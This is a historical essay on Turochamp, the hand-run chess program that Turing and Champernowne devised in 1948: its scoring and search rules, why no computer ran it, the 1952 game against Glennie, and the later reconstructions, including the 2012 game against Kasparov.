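# Turochamp, the chess program Turing ran by hand, as a case of software ahead of hardware

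## How Turing came to write a chess program no computer ran, 1941–1951

Turochamp is a set of rules for playing chess that the British mathematician Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne devised in the late summer of 1948. Its name joins their surnames. The rules amount to a computer program in ordinary language, because a person who follows them from any position should arrive at a move without using any judgement about chess. No computer ran them in Turing's lifetime. Turing worked through a version by hand, most famously in a 1952 game against a colleague, Alick Glennie. Writers on computing therefore cite Turochamp as software that came before its hardware. Whether that description fits depends largely on dates and on why no computer ran the program at the time.

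### Computers, paper machines and game trees

A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a user can give it a new task by loading new instructions. Earlier electronic machines lacked this feature. Jack Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), an annotated collection of Turing's papers, gives the example of Colossus, a codebreaking machine that began work in December 1943. Operators had to change its wiring with plugs and switches to give it a new task.

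Turing also had a substitute for a computer, which he called a paper machine. It was a definite set of rules that a person carried out by hand. In chess, the person did the arithmetic and played the move the rules determined.

Turing pointed out in a 1953 essay that a machine with infinite speed and unlimited storage could follow every line of play to the end of the game and then work backwards, marking each position as won, drawn or lost. This is practical for noughts and crosses but hopeless for chess, which has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games by a 1950 estimate of the American information theorist Claude Shannon. A practical program therefore stops after a few plies (a ply is one move by one player) and gives each position it has reached a number, called the evaluation, that estimates which side stands better. The simplest evaluation adds up the values of the pieces. As Champernowne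 remembered it, Turochamp counted 10 for a pawn, 30 for a knight or bishop, 50 for a rook and 100 for a queen.

Minimax is a rule for using evaluations to choose a move, on the assumption that the opponent will always make the best reply. Suppose material is level, White is choosing between two moves, and Black has two replies to each. Positive numbers favour White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation | Worst case for White |
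|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a defended pawn | Black takes the queen | +10 − 100 = −90 | −90 |
| | Black plays elsewhere | +10 | |
| Knight makes a quiet move | Black takes a pawn | −10 | −10 |
| | Black plays elsewhere | 0 | |

Black chooses the reply, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest number that can follow it. The queen's capture is worth min(−90, +10) = −90, and the knight move is worth min(−10, 0) = −10. White chooses the higher value, max(−90, −10) = −10, and moves the knight. Taking the pawn with the queen would lose the queen unless Black replied carelessly.

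The example also has a flaw that troubled the early designers. If White could recapture after Black takes the pawn, the knight move might lose no material, or even win some, but a search of exactly two plies stops before the recapture. The designers therefore followed captures and other forcing moves further than quiet ones.

### From Bletchley Park to the summer of 1948

Turing was thinking about mechanical chess by 1941, while he worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In a 1998 speech quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Jack Good, a mathematician there, recalled discussing chess-playing machines with Turing in 1941. Donald Michie, another young codebreaker, told Copeland that Turing often spoke during the war of machines that would solve problems by using rules of thumb to guide a search through possible solutions. Colleagues also remembered Turing trying out minimax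 and what is now called best-first search, which ranks moves by a rough score and examines the most promising first. A typewritten paper on machine intelligence that Turing circulated at Bletchley is lost.

Copeland thinks that codebreaking probably shaped these ideas. The bombe, the machine Turing helped design against the German Enigma cipher, searched through possible Enigma settings and left a small number for people to test by hand. Searching through chess positions is much the same kind of problem.

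After the war Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory near London to design a stored-program computer, the Automatic Computing Engine. He drafted the proposal in late 1945, and the laboratory's executive committee received it in February 1946. Turing listed ten uses for the machine, of which the first was calculating range tables for artillery and the last was chess. *A Checkered Past* (2019), a master's thesis on the history of game-playing programs, recounts that Turing expected the machine to find winning combinations about three moves deep on either side, and then asked whether it could play the game as a whole. He predicted that it would probably play "very good chess". The laboratory's later proposals for the machine dropped chess in favour of aircraft and explosives.

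Turing returned to chess in a 1947 London lecture, the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. He suggested that a chess machine might learn from its own experience. In the 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", he hypothesized that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". He also sketched an imitation game played over a chessboard, in which a player tries to tell a human opponent from a paper machine.

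These documents lacked a worked-out procedure for choosing a move, and Turing and Champernowne tried to supply one. The original rules do not survive, and the main evidence for them is a letter that Champernowne wrote to the magazine *Computer Chess* in 1980, which Copeland reprints. By this account, the rules estimated how much any move would change White's net advantage over Black. Captures counted most, on the scale given above, with "something huge, say 5000" for the king. Each additional square to which a piece could move was worth 1 point. There were small bonuses for castling (3 points), for advancing a passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn left to stop it (1 or 2 points), and for bringing a rook to the seventh rank, the row on which the enemy pawns start (4 points, "perhaps"). Turing and Champernowne made no provision for the endgame.

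The scoring is the best-preserved part of Turochamp, but Turing and Champernowne had put most of their effort into deciding which moves to follow up. Champernowne's letter gives only an outline of how they did this. They followed captures at least until no further capture was possible, took checks and forcing moves further, and dropped moves that looked pointless. Champernowne called his memory of this part "infuriatingly weak" and warned that later reading about other people's systems might have coloured the rest.

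Turing and Champernowne tested their rules against Champernowne's wife, a beginner at chess, who "took on the system and lost". The two men concluded that a computer programmed in this way would have a fair chance of beating a beginner. One game is slight evidence for that, especially since Champernowne suspected that they had been "a bit slapdash" and had made a number of slips in the tedious arithmetic. The game does show that two people with pencil and paper could play a complete game by following their rules, at least loosely.

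### Turochamp and the first computers

Turochamp came a few months after the first stored-program computer and years after Colossus, although a common version of the story has Turing writing a chess program before computers existed. A timeline by Copeland and Diane Proudfoot on the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* page gives 21 June 1948 as the day the first stored-program computer ran. It was the "Baby", a small experimental machine at Manchester University. Champernowne dated the work on Turochamp to the late summer of that year. On 18 September, according to the archive catalogue of King's College Cambridge, Turing wrote to Good that he was about to make a record of the chess machine.

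A stored-program computer, the Baby, existed in the summer of 1948, but no such computer could yet have played chess. The Baby stored 32 words of 32 bits each and had seven operations, according to Our Computer Heritage, an archive on early British machines. A chessboard has 64 squares, and four bits are enough to record what stands on each, so the position alone would have filled 8 of the 32 words. The remaining 24 could not have held a chess program.

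Others were also working on computer chess. Between 1941 and 1945, the German engineer Konrad Zuse wrote chess routines in Plankalkül, a programming language he had designed, also without a computer to run them on. Shannon presented *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* at an American engineering convention in March 1949 and published it in 1950. He chose chess because its rules and goal are sharply defined and it is neither trivial nor too hard for a satisfactory solution. The work closest to Turing's was Machiavelli, a rival paper machine by Michie and Shaun Wylie, another Bletchley codebreaker. Turing wanted to write up Turochamp partly so that the two programs could play each other, though he complained that Machiavelli looked only one move ahead. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Shaun Wylie* page, the match never took place.

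By 1950 Turing was recommending paper machines to other researchers. He did so in a symposium discussion of a paper by the psychiatrist Eliot Slater, who had gathered statistics on mobility, the number of moves open to each side. *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* prints sceptical remarks by D. K. C. MacDonald and F. L. Stumpers before Turing's. MacDonald saw little value in building a chess machine and compared it to a machine for smoking tobacco. Stumpers had discussed Shannon's design with the former world champion Max Euwe, and both doubted that it would play better than an average club player.

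Turing replied by urging experiment. He agreed with MacDonald that special-purpose chess machines would be too much trouble. He thought programming a computer would be more rewarding, "but not everyone has a computer". Anyone could make a paper machine, however, by laying down definite rules and obeying them, using only a board and men and perhaps pencil and paper. He described this as programming oneself. For Turing, then, working by hand was a research method as well as a way round missing equipment, because it let a designer find out how a set of rules worked before anyone had coded it.

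### Why no machine ran it

Turing was himself one of the few people who did have a computer. He had moved to Manchester in 1948, and in February 1951 the engineering firm Ferranti delivered its first Mark I to the university, according to the University of Manchester's *The Ferranti Mark 1*. (Copeland's collection has February 1952 for the installation, which cannot be right, since it also has a chess program running on the machine in November 1951.)

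There are two accounts of what happened next. According to Copeland, who cites a chapter Michie published in 1966, Turing started to code Turochamp for the Mark I but never finished. ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* says the same of both Turochamp and Machiavelli, though it may well rely on the same testimony. *A Checkered Past* says instead that Turing tried to adapt the program and failed because the machine lacked the "speed or space".

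The Mark I had little memory. Its fast memory held 512 words of 20 bits, with one instruction per word. Everything else sat on a magnetic drum and had to pass through the fast memory in small pages. According to Our Computer Heritage, programmers could in practice use about 8,000 words of the drum. Each instruction took about 1.2 milliseconds, so the machine ran roughly 800 a second.

The chess program that did run on this machine helps show the effect of its limits. Dietrich Prinz, who worked for Ferranti and had learned to program at seminars given by Turing and Cicely Popplewell, got it working in November 1951. It solved mate-in-two problems, in which White must find a move that forces checkmate on the next move whatever Black replies. The program tried every possible move until it found the solution, without evaluating positions. Prinz simplified the game by leaving out castling, pawn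 promotion, the pawn's double step and capture en passant. Even so, the first problem took about fifteen minutes. The program tried some 450 moves, or one every two seconds, and spent much of the time on self-checks and transfers to and from the drum.

In a middlegame position with about thirty legal moves for each side, looking two plies ahead produces some 900 positions. At Prinz's rate of two seconds per position, the Mark I would have needed roughly half an hour for one Turochamp move, not counting the time to follow captures and calculate scores. Turing's standard for a reasonably good chess machine was a passable move after two or three minutes. A more efficient program might have been somewhat faster, but Turochamp would probably still have been painfully slow on the Mark I.

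A slow program can still run, however, and a second program on the same computer weakens the claim that Turochamp was too large for it. According to Link's *Programming ENTER*, Christopher Strachey, a schoolmaster, wrote a draughts program of over a thousand instructions, about twice what the fast memory could hold, so it had to rely on the drum. By the summer of 1952 it played complete games at a reasonable speed, looking three to four turns ahead with simple rules of thumb. Draughts is easier to code than chess because it has fewer kinds of piece and uses only half the squares. Strachey's success therefore does not prove that Turochamp would have fitted, but it shows that the Mark I could run a program of the same general type.

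The evidence favours the view that Turochamp never ran because Turing did not finish coding it. Michie knew Turing, shared his interest in chess machines, and had an unfinished program of his own. The thesis cites a source for Turing's failure but none for its explanation that the computer was too weak. The Computer History Museum's *First Tests* page does describe the computer as too weak for a full game, but it is discussing Prinz's program. Limits on speed and memory may have discouraged Turing from going on, though Copeland gives no reason for his stopping. Turing may also have seen little need to finish. He held that a digital computer with enough storage can carry out any calculation that can be explained unambiguously in English, and on that view the written rules had already settled whether a machine could play. Nobody tested whether the Mark I could run Turochamp, because nobody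 ever gave it a complete program.

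## The published rules and the 1952 game against Glennie

The 1948 rules are lost, so later writers and programmers have worked from the rules in Turing's essay "Chess", first published in Bowden's *Faster Than Thought* (1953), a survey of early computing. Turing's typescript of the essay also survives.

The published rules may differ a good deal from the ones Turing and Champernowne tried out in 1948. Champernowne recalled adding material and mobility into a single score, in which ten extra squares to move to were worth as much as a pawn. In the published rules, material comes first and position only breaks ties. Champernowne also remembered following up checks, whereas the published rules follow up only captures and checkmates. He was recalling this 32 years later, so some of these differences may be errors of memory. Haworth (2013), in *Turing, Kasparov and the future*, treats the published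 rules as a second chess program, distinct from Turochamp. ChessBase calls both programs Turochamp, and that usage has persisted.

### How the rules choose a move

Turing first considered a simpler scheme, in which the machine looks at every sequence of four plies and picks the move with the best outcome. He wrote that its weakness was following all lines equally far. He wanted the machine to spend more effort on promising moves, so he defined which moves it had to examine and called them "considerable".

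The machine plays White. All of its possible moves are considerable, and so are all of Black's replies. After those two plies, only these moves qualify:

- a recapture, if the capture before it was considerable
- the capture of an undefended piece
- the capture of a piece by one of lower value
- a move that gives checkmate

A position with no considerable moves is "dead", and the machine stops there and adds up the value of each side's pieces. Turing valued a pawn at 1, a knight at 3, a bishop at 3½, a rook at 5 and a queen at 10, with 1,000 for checkmate. He then divided White's total, W, by Black's total, B.

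Dividing may seem odd when subtracting would also show who is ahead. Turing's reason was that subtraction gives the leading side no incentive to exchange pieces, which is usually good policy for a player who has more of them. Each side starts with 41 points. Suppose White has won a pawn and all the other pieces are still on the board:

W/B = 41/40 = 1.025

If the two sides now exchange queens, each loses 10 points:

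W/B = 31/30 = 1.033

White's lead is one point in both cases, but the ratio has risen, so the rules favour the exchange. When White is a pawn behind, the same exchange lowers the ratio from 40/41 to 30/31, so the rules avoid it. *Comparison to historical games*, a page about a modern re-implementation of the program, tests both methods on the Glennie game. They give different moves only at move 17, where the chess program Stockfish rates the move found by subtraction as winning and the move found by division as a draw. One position is not enough to show which method is better.

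The machine works backwards from the dead positions by minimax. Since captures are not compulsory, a player may also decline every considerable move after the first two plies, and the position then counts as if it were dead. The option does not apply in the first two plies because the machine already examines every move there.

Suppose material is level and White's queen takes a pawn that another pawn defends. Black's pawn takes the queen, which leaves White with 31 points and Black with 40, a ratio of 0.775. If a White knight can now take that pawn, and no further captures follow, the ratio becomes 31/39, or 0.795. This is better for White than stopping at 0.775, so the queen's capture is worth 0.795. A quiet move that keeps material level is worth 1, so White does not take the pawn with the queen.

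These rules are less exact than Turing implied when he said they "could without difficulty be made into a machine programme". He defined a dead position as one with no considerable moves, but then explained this as a position "more than two moves ahead" in which no capture, recapture or mate is possible. A queen's capture of a defended pawn can be possible without being considerable, so a position can be dead under the first definition but not the second. The phrase "more than two" also leaves the depth of the full search uncertain. Haworth describes it as two plies and ChessBase as three.

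### Breaking ties by position

In most positions several moves lead to the same material value. The machine then chooses the one with the highest position-play value, a score for the board as it stands immediately after White's move. Turing left out any looking ahead here to save work. The score covers White's pieces and the Black king:

| What the score covers | Points |
|---|---|
| Queen, rook, bishop or knight | Square root of its number of moves, counting a capture as two |
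| Rook, bishop or knight with a defender | 1.0, plus 0.5 for a second defender |
| White king's mobility | Square root of its number of moves, leaving out castling |
| White king's vulnerability | Minus the square root of the moves a queen would have from its square |
| Castling | 1.0 for keeping the right to castle, 1.0 more if castling is possible next move, 1.0 more for castling |
| Pawn | 0.2 for each rank advanced, 0.3 if a piece other than a pawn defends it |
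| Black king | 1.0 for a threat of checkmate, 0.5 for check |

The square root rewards a player for bringing idle pieces into the game. A piece that goes from no moves to one gains a point, while a piece that goes from 12 moves to 13 gains only about 0.1. The fourth line of the table measures how exposed the king is, since a queen on the king's square could move along the same lines that an enemy queen, rook or bishop might use to attack it.

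White's first move against Glennie, e4, illustrates the arithmetic. The move advances the pawn in front of the king two squares. (Chess notation names squares by file, a to h from White's left, and by rank, 1 to 8 from White's side.) No first move can win or lose material within the search, so the choice depends on position.

| Effect of 1.e4 | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Queen can make 4 moves, up from 0 | √4 − √0 | +2.0 |
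| King's bishop can make 5 moves, up from 0 | √5 − √0 | +2.2 |
| King's knight can make 3 moves, up from 2 | √3 − √2 | +0.3 |
| King can make 1 move, up from 0 | √1 − √0 | +1.0 |
| A queen on the king's square could make 2 moves, up from 0 | −√2 | −1.4 |
| Pawn advances two ranks | 2 × 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Pawn no longer has a piece defending it | | −0.3 |
| Total | | +4.2 |

Turing recorded 4.2 for this move, which agrees with his rules. He also marked it with an asterisk, meaning that every other move scored lower, but the later reconstruction contradicts this.

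### What one move would have cost

Turing did not say how long a complete move would take, but two speeds in his essay allow a rough estimate. He supposed that a person might count the 30 possible moves in a position in 45 seconds and a machine in 1 second. Assume that every position offers 30 moves and that the player lists them all in each position, including those after Black's reply, where the rules require a search for captures. That means one list for the current position, 30 after White's moves and 900 after Black's replies:

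1 + 30 + 900 = 931 lists

At Turing's speeds, a machine would need 931 seconds, or 15.5 minutes, and a person about 11.6 hours. Neither figure includes following up captures or working out scores. Even without that work, Turing's imagined machine would have taken five to eight times as long as his target of two or three minutes.

The estimate for a person is also far above the times ChessBase reports, which are more than half an hour per move in one passage and fifteen to twenty minutes in another. A person can spot captures without listing every move, so 931 full lists is too many. But even the 31 lists needed to write down White's moves and Black's replies would take 23 minutes, before any evaluation. Turing must have dismissed many moves at a glance, as a chess player naturally would. The rules do not allow this, and programmers later found errors in his play that probably came from such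 shortcuts.

Turing's figure for the machine was also optimistic. According to *Faster Than Thought*, he wrote the essay some months before Prinz's mate-in-two program first ran in November 1951. At that program's speed of two seconds per move, a list of 30 moves would take a minute and all 931 lists would take 15.5 hours. The earlier half-hour estimate left out the search for captures in the 900 positions. In its account of the experiment, *Faster Than Thought* concludes that both programming technique and machines needed considerable improvement before a computer could play a successful game against a person.

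### The game

Turing's essay describes the opponent only as "a weak player who did not know the system". ChessBase identifies him as Alick Glennie and gives the usual date for the game, 1952, while Haworth gives 1951. Turing wrote the essay before November 1951, so the earlier date fits better if the game was in it from the start. But he may have added the game later, since its ending changed between the typescript and the printed book.

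The fourth move shows how strictly material outranks position. Bringing the queen's bishop to d2 would have scored 3.6 for position, but it would have blocked the queen's defence of a pawn on d4, which Black could then have taken. The program instead brought out a knight, which scored 2.0.

On moves 7 and 8, Turochamp pushed its two edge pawns, to h4 and a4. In his note, Turing called these moves "most inappropriate" from a positional point of view, but they follow directly from the scoring. The first advance earned 0.4 for two ranks and 0.7 for giving the rook behind it three moves instead of one, for Turing's recorded total of 1.1. The second earned 0.4 and 0.6 in the same way. "Chess: Breaking the Code", a chapter published by New in Chess, calls these advances "eerily predictive" of AlphaZero, a far stronger program that also often pushes its edge pawns. The resemblance is probably a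 coincidence, since Turing's rules would reward such a push whenever it gave a rook more room, whether or not it helped White's game.

The program, playing White, was two pawns ahead after twelve moves. Glennie had let one of its pawns capture its way to b7, one step from promotion, with a bishop on a6 guarding it. On move 15 Glennie played a knight to c5, where it attacked both the bishop and the pawn (a fork). The program replied by attacking a Black bishop with its rook, which delayed the loss by a move (Turing wrote "Heads in the sand!" in his notes). Then its own bishop retreated and the knight took the pawn.

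The rules could not have detected this fork in advance. White's move was the first ply and the knight's move to c5 the second. White's bishop would retreat on the third ply, but a retreat is not a considerable move, so the search stopped before the fourth ply, on which Black took the pawn.

The typescript and the printed book diverge at move 21, when White recaptures a bishop on c3. In the typescript, a pawn recaptures. Black's queen, knight and rook then close in on the White king while a White bishop takes a pawn on a7, a move Turing annotated "Fiddling while Rome burns". Facing mate, the program gives up a bishop and then a rook, each with check. Black must respond to each check, so the sacrifices push the mate beyond the two plies that the program searches in full. Programmers later named this the horizon effect. On move 29, White's other bishop retreats and Black gives mate. ChessBase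 could not make sense of this finish, apparently because the old English notation counts ranks from the mover's own side of the board. When the moves are read that way, Black's last three rook moves are to b2, a2 and a1, and the mate is valid.

In the printed version a bishop recaptures on c3. The game stays fairly even until move 29, when White's queen takes a pawn on d6. Black moves a rook to d8, pinning the queen to the king, so White can get at most a rook for the queen. White resigns, "on the advice of his trainer". Again, Black's gain would have come on the fourth ply.

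ChessBase assumes that the typescript came first and that Turing corrected it. The rules lend this some support. Both recaptures win the same bishop, so the choice should depend on position, and White's bishop scores 2.8 on c3 against 1.7 if it stays on d2 and the pawn recaptures. Recapturing with the bishop also gives the queen, rook and king more mobility. Judging by Haworth's list of where its moves differ from Turing's, the ChessBase engine also recaptures with the bishop. But only the first twenty moves are the same in both records, and a correction at move 21 would not explain where Black's later moves came from. Turing and Glennie may have resumed play from the corrected position, or Turing may have supplied both sides' moves himself.

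### Turing's verdict on his program

Turing called the program "quite defenceless" against forks and useless in the endgame, for which he recommended an entirely different set of rules. He thought it would not be difficult to make the program detect simple forks in advance, but he left the flaw in because he did not claim that the rules were particularly good. He also suggested that a machine might improve its own play by trying different piece values and keeping those that worked best.

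Turing called the system "a caricature of my own play". He had based it on introspection about how he chose his moves, with considerable simplifications, and he found that it made oversights very like his own. He blamed both its oversights and his on a poor choice of which moves to consider.

Despite this resemblance, Turing argued that a program with its author's judgement could beat its author by looking a move further ahead in the same time. He compared the view that nobody can program a machine to play better than they do themselves to the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. As far as he knew, both were false. He suggested that people accept them because ordinary experience supports them and because they suspect there is a neat proof that they would be embarrassed not to see.

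Turing warned that the advantage was smaller than people might suppose, because computers were much better at calculating cosines than at listing chess moves. By his own figures, each additional ply multiplies the work by about 30, so a machine 45 times as fast as a person gains little more than one ply. On the assumptions used above, searching three full plies takes 27,931 lists, or 7.8 hours by machine, which is less than the 11.6 hours a person would need for two. The extra ply would have revealed Glennie's fork, because the search would have included the bishop's retreat and the capture that followed. The argument still depended on a machine as fast as the one Turing imagined. Prinz's program would have needed a minute to try 30 moves, which is slower than the 45 seconds per list that Turing allowed a person.

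## The reconstruction, from 2004 to the 2012 game with Kasparov

Mathias Feist wrote the reconstruction of Turing's program in 2004 for ChessBase, a chess software company in Hamburg, working from Turing's published description and the Glennie game. It became widely known in June 2012, when the former world champion Garry Kasparov played against it in Manchester. The 2004 date may be slightly late, because the Chessprogramming wiki's *Turochamp* page lists a forum post from 12 November 2003 titled "New Chessbase Engine called 'Turing'". (An engine chooses chess moves and leaves the display of the board to other software.) *The History Of Computer Chess*, an article on Chess.com, gives the year as 2000 and credits Feist jointly with Ken Thompson, but according to ChessBase, Thompson became involved only after Feist had problems with the engine.

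ChessBase adds that nobody seems to have programmed Turing's rules before. An obvious candidate is Alex Bell, a British programmer whose book *The Machine Plays Chess?* (1978) is among ChessBase's references. Bell wrote a chess program in 1967, but the Chessprogramming wiki's *Atlas* page says it evaluated positions purely by mobility, so it did not follow Turing's rules. He later worked on another program, Master, with two colleagues, but that doesn't contradict ChessBase's claim either. The claim may well be right, though a private experiment from those decades could easily have gone unrecorded.

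### Looking for the bug

Feist's engine chose a different first move from Turing's in the Glennie game. The ChessBase article counts ten such differences over the whole game, but the annotated game printed with it marks eleven. The team spent some weeks rereading Turing's papers without finding an error, then consulted Thompson, a computer-chess pioneer and co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson wrote a separate program from his own reading of the rules, and it produced most of the same differences. This made a simple coding error unlikely, though both programmers could have misread an unclear rule in the same way.

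Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, took the problem to Donald Michie, Turing's wartime colleague. Friedel suggested that Turing might have tired after fifteen moves. Michie told him to stop looking for a bug in the program and said "you should look for it in Alan Turing". Michie thought Turing cared about the general principle, not the details.

Tiredness cannot explain the first move. Turing advanced the king's pawn two squares (1.e4), while the engine advanced it one square (1.e3). Both moves open the same lines for White's pieces, so the scores differ in only two places:

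| Part of the score | 1.e4 | 1.e3 |
|---|---|---|
| Added mobility of queen, bishop, knight and king | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| Pawn advance | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| King vulnerability | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Pawn loses its defender | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | +4.2 | +4.4 |

The shorter advance, 1.e3, scores 0.2 less for the pawn but 0.4 more for the king's safety, because it leaves one open square in front of the king instead of two. Feist concluded that Turing had calculated 1.e4 correctly and had never calculated 1.e3. Turing had probably noticed that the pawn would score 0.2 less and assumed that everything else was equal, since a chess player would hardly think about the king's safety on move one.

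A later departure, Turing's rook move to g1 on move 15 (15.Rg1), allowed Black to win a pawn. It left White's queen on e2 as the only defender of both a pawn on f3 and a bishop on a6. Black's bishop could take the pawn, and after the queen recaptured, Black's queen could take the bishop. White would lose a bishop and a pawn for a bishop, and the material ratio would fall from 38/36 (1.056) to 33.5/32.5 (1.031). Turing's rules require the machine to examine every capture in this line. Playing the rook to h3 would have avoided the loss, because the rook could then recapture on f3 while the queen kept guarding the bishop. The engine instead retreated a knight to b1, which opens a line for White to take a bishop on b4 if Black's queen leaves to capture on a6.

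Turing had looked for this kind of danger. In his notes, he rejected castling on the same move because an exchange of pieces would let Black's queen take a pawn, but he did not apply the same test to the move he chose.

As further evidence of human error, ChessBase says that Champernowne assisted Turing during the 1952 game and quotes his remark about being "slapdash" and making slips in the arithmetic. But in the full letter, which Copeland reprints in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Champernowne is describing the trial of the 1948 rules against his wife, and he never mentions Glennie, Turing's opponent in 1952. The remark shows that such calculations were easy to get wrong, but it is not evidence that Champernowne assisted in the 1952 game or that Turing made errors in it.

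Turing's arithmetic was mostly right at the start of that game. His typescript gives scores of 4.2, 3.1, 3.1 and 2.0 for the first four moves, and all but the third follow from the published rules. The third should be 2.6, the figure in ChessBase's annotated game. Advancing the pawn to d4 leaves the knight on c3 with one defender instead of two, and Turing seems to have missed that loss of 0.5. Friedel told Michie that the engine often gave exactly Turing's values in the opening. ChessBase's article contains a mistake about move 4. It says that the engine selects a pawn capture there because Turing's knight move to f3 adds only 0.8. That figure omits 0.2 for the capture the knight could make next, 0.5 for its second defender and 0.5 for a second defender of the bishop on f1. Adding these gives Turing's 2.0, and ChessBase's annotated game marks no departure at that move.

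### Turing's shortcuts and alpha-beta pruning

ChessBase describes Turing's habit of dismissing inferior moves as an unwitting use of alpha-beta pruning, a technique it dates to about five years later. Alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot change the result of a minimax search. Suppose White has already found a move that keeps the material ratio level at 1, and next considers taking a defended pawn with the queen. Once the search finds that Black can take the queen and keep White's ratio below 1, it can reject the pawn capture without examining Black's other replies. Those replies could only lower the move's value, because Black will choose whichever is worst for White.

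Alpha-beta pruning searches fewer lines but finds the same value for the chosen move as a search of every line. Turing's rules use position to decide between moves of equal material value, so the program may discard a move only after showing that it is strictly worse in material.

Turing's note on castling resembles alpha-beta, since he rejected the move after finding a single damaging reply, but his choice of first move, which ChessBase discusses at length, does not. His rules choose between 1.e4 and 1.e3 by position-play value, which involves no looking ahead, so there are no replies to prune. He discarded the higher-scoring move because he mistakenly thought it was worse. Alpha-beta could not have produced the error on move 15 either, because it has to check every Black reply to the move it finally selects. Turing was using a chess player's judgement to save himself work, and this sometimes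 led him to a different move from the one his rules would have chosen.

### How much the text leaves open

Turing's errors explain some of the departures, but different programmers have also produced different programs from his text. PyTuroChamp is an independent open-source version written in Python. *Comparison to historical games* reports that, with the settings that best match the Glennie game, it departs from Turing's play on 12 of White's 29 moves, against 11 for the ChessBase engine. The two programs depart together on only seven moves, and on four of those they choose the same replacement. They agree with each other on 17 moves, no more often than either agrees with Turing.

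Some of the differences are deliberate. According to PyTuroChamp's *Engine descriptions*, the program normally subtracts Black's material from White's instead of dividing, and it examines moves in an order chosen for speed. It also has optional tables that reward pieces for standing on particular squares. It plays 1.e3 with the tables off and 1.e4 with them set to a higher value. *Engine descriptions* suggests that Turing might have added something similar after seeing the program run. That is plausible, but a programmer who adjusts the rules until they produce 1.e4 may be building Turing's oversight into them.

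PyTuroChamp's author also reports a suspected bug in the ChessBase engine. On move 3 against Kasparov, the engine put a knight on h3, at the edge of the board. Andre Adrian pointed out that the knight would have more mobility on f3. Adrian's reason is incomplete because, although the knight has five moves on f3 instead of three and gains a second defender, it cuts the queen from four moves to one. With Turing's rounded square roots, both knight moves add 1.5 to the score. The suspicion still looks justified, because PyTuroChamp's choice, pushing the pawn in front of the rook two squares to h4, adds 1.8, with 0.4 from the pawn and 1.4 from the rook.

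The programmers have not agreed on how far the program should look ahead. ChessBase writes of a "prescribed three-ply search", but it set its engine to two plies for the game with Kasparov. Turing's definition of considerable moves gives two full plies. PyTuroChamp matches the Glennie game best at that depth, and another independent version, which a programmer called herohde runs as a bot on Lichess, also searches two plies in full.

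Turing's two definitions of a dead position create a further difficulty, because one of ChessBase's own examples depends on which one the program uses. The engine rejects Turing's fifth move, a bishop to d2, and ChessBase justifies this with a line in which Black's bishop takes a defended knight partway through a series of captures. Turing valued a bishop above a knight, so this capture is not considerable. A program that stops when no considerable moves remain would not examine it, but one that continues until no captures are possible would. A shorter line, 5...Bxc3 6.Bxc3 Nxe4, also wins a pawn for Black, and the program would examine every capture in it under either definition. Turing's move therefore looks like a mistake under both, although PyTuroChamp chooses it too.

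Turing also gave points for defended pieces without saying whether a pinned piece counts as a defender. A pinned piece cannot legally recapture if doing so would expose its king. This mattered as early as move 4 against Glennie, when a Black bishop was pinning the knight that guarded White's pawn on e4. Turing's scoring rules are precise enough for separate programmers to get the same numbers, but programmers have to make some decisions of their own about the search. The ChessBase engine is one reasonable reading of the published rules, so its moves do not establish what Turing "should" have played wherever those decisions affect the result.

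### The game in Manchester

Kasparov played the engine on 25 June 2012, at the end of a lecture with Friedel at the Alan Turing Centenary Conference. The University of Manchester's *Kasparov versus Turing* (2012) announced it as the first public match against Turing's program. Kasparov played Black and won in 16 moves.

The game was decided when the engine missed a fork, the same kind of mistake that had lost Turing's program a pawn against Glennie. On move 5 the engine placed a bishop on d3, where a Black pawn advancing to e4 could attack both the bishop and White's queen on f3. Kasparov pushed the pawn, and the engine gave up the bishop for two pawns. The moves published by ChessBase (2012) show that with a five-ply search the engine would have played a different fifth move.

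The end of the game again showed the limits of a two-ply search. White's rook move on move 15 let Black's queen take a pawn on h2 with check. White's king had only one legal move, and the queen then mated by capturing on f2. The mate came on the fourth ply, after a forced king move that was neither a capture nor a mate, so the program's rules did not extend the search that far. At five plies, the engine would have captured the knight that supported the attack. Kasparov had played two practice games against this deeper version the evening before, and it lasted 27 and 30 moves.

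Kasparov excused the program's quick defeat by pointing to the two-ply setting. He compared the program to an early car, which people might laugh at now but which was still "an incredible achievement", and thought it would give an amateur serious problems. In the lecture he said that at five seconds a move it could probably beat most amateurs. He was speaking at a celebration of Turing, and a beginner's loss to the 1948 rules and a weak player's win against the later ones don't give that estimate much support. The estimate also applies to a stronger program than the one Turing worked through by hand, because five seconds a move allows a much deeper search.

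ChessBase reports that on a modern computer the engine needs less than five milliseconds to score every legal move in a position and choose one. At that speed, all 29 of the program's moves against Glennie would take about 0.15 seconds. By ChessBase's lower estimate, Turing spent fifteen to twenty minutes on each move, at least 180,000 times as long, even though he skipped work that the engine does in full. If each extra ply multiplies the work by about 30, two more plies would raise five milliseconds to 4.5 seconds. This agrees fairly well with ChessBase's later analysis of the Kasparov game, in which the engine had five seconds a move and mostly searched four plies deep, occasionally five or six.

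## What the case shows about ideas that wait for hardware

Most writers who describe Turochamp as software ahead of its hardware give the idea only a sentence or two. Friedel and Kasparov, writing for ChessBase, call it "an amazing fact" that the first chess program came a few years before the invention of computers. They credit Turing with knowing that programmable machines were on the way and would be able to play chess. They have the order wrong, since the Manchester Baby ran shortly before Turing and Champernowne started work on the program. Copeland says it didn't trouble Turing that no computer could run the program, because he expected computers to become fast and sophisticated enough before long.

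Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, calls Turing's combination of search and evaluation "the design that is still used in today's programs". *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, counts Turing's program, which it dates to 1951, as the first that could play a full game. The same group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts instead from a program that Alex Bernstein wrote for an IBM computer in 1957, and finds that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level.

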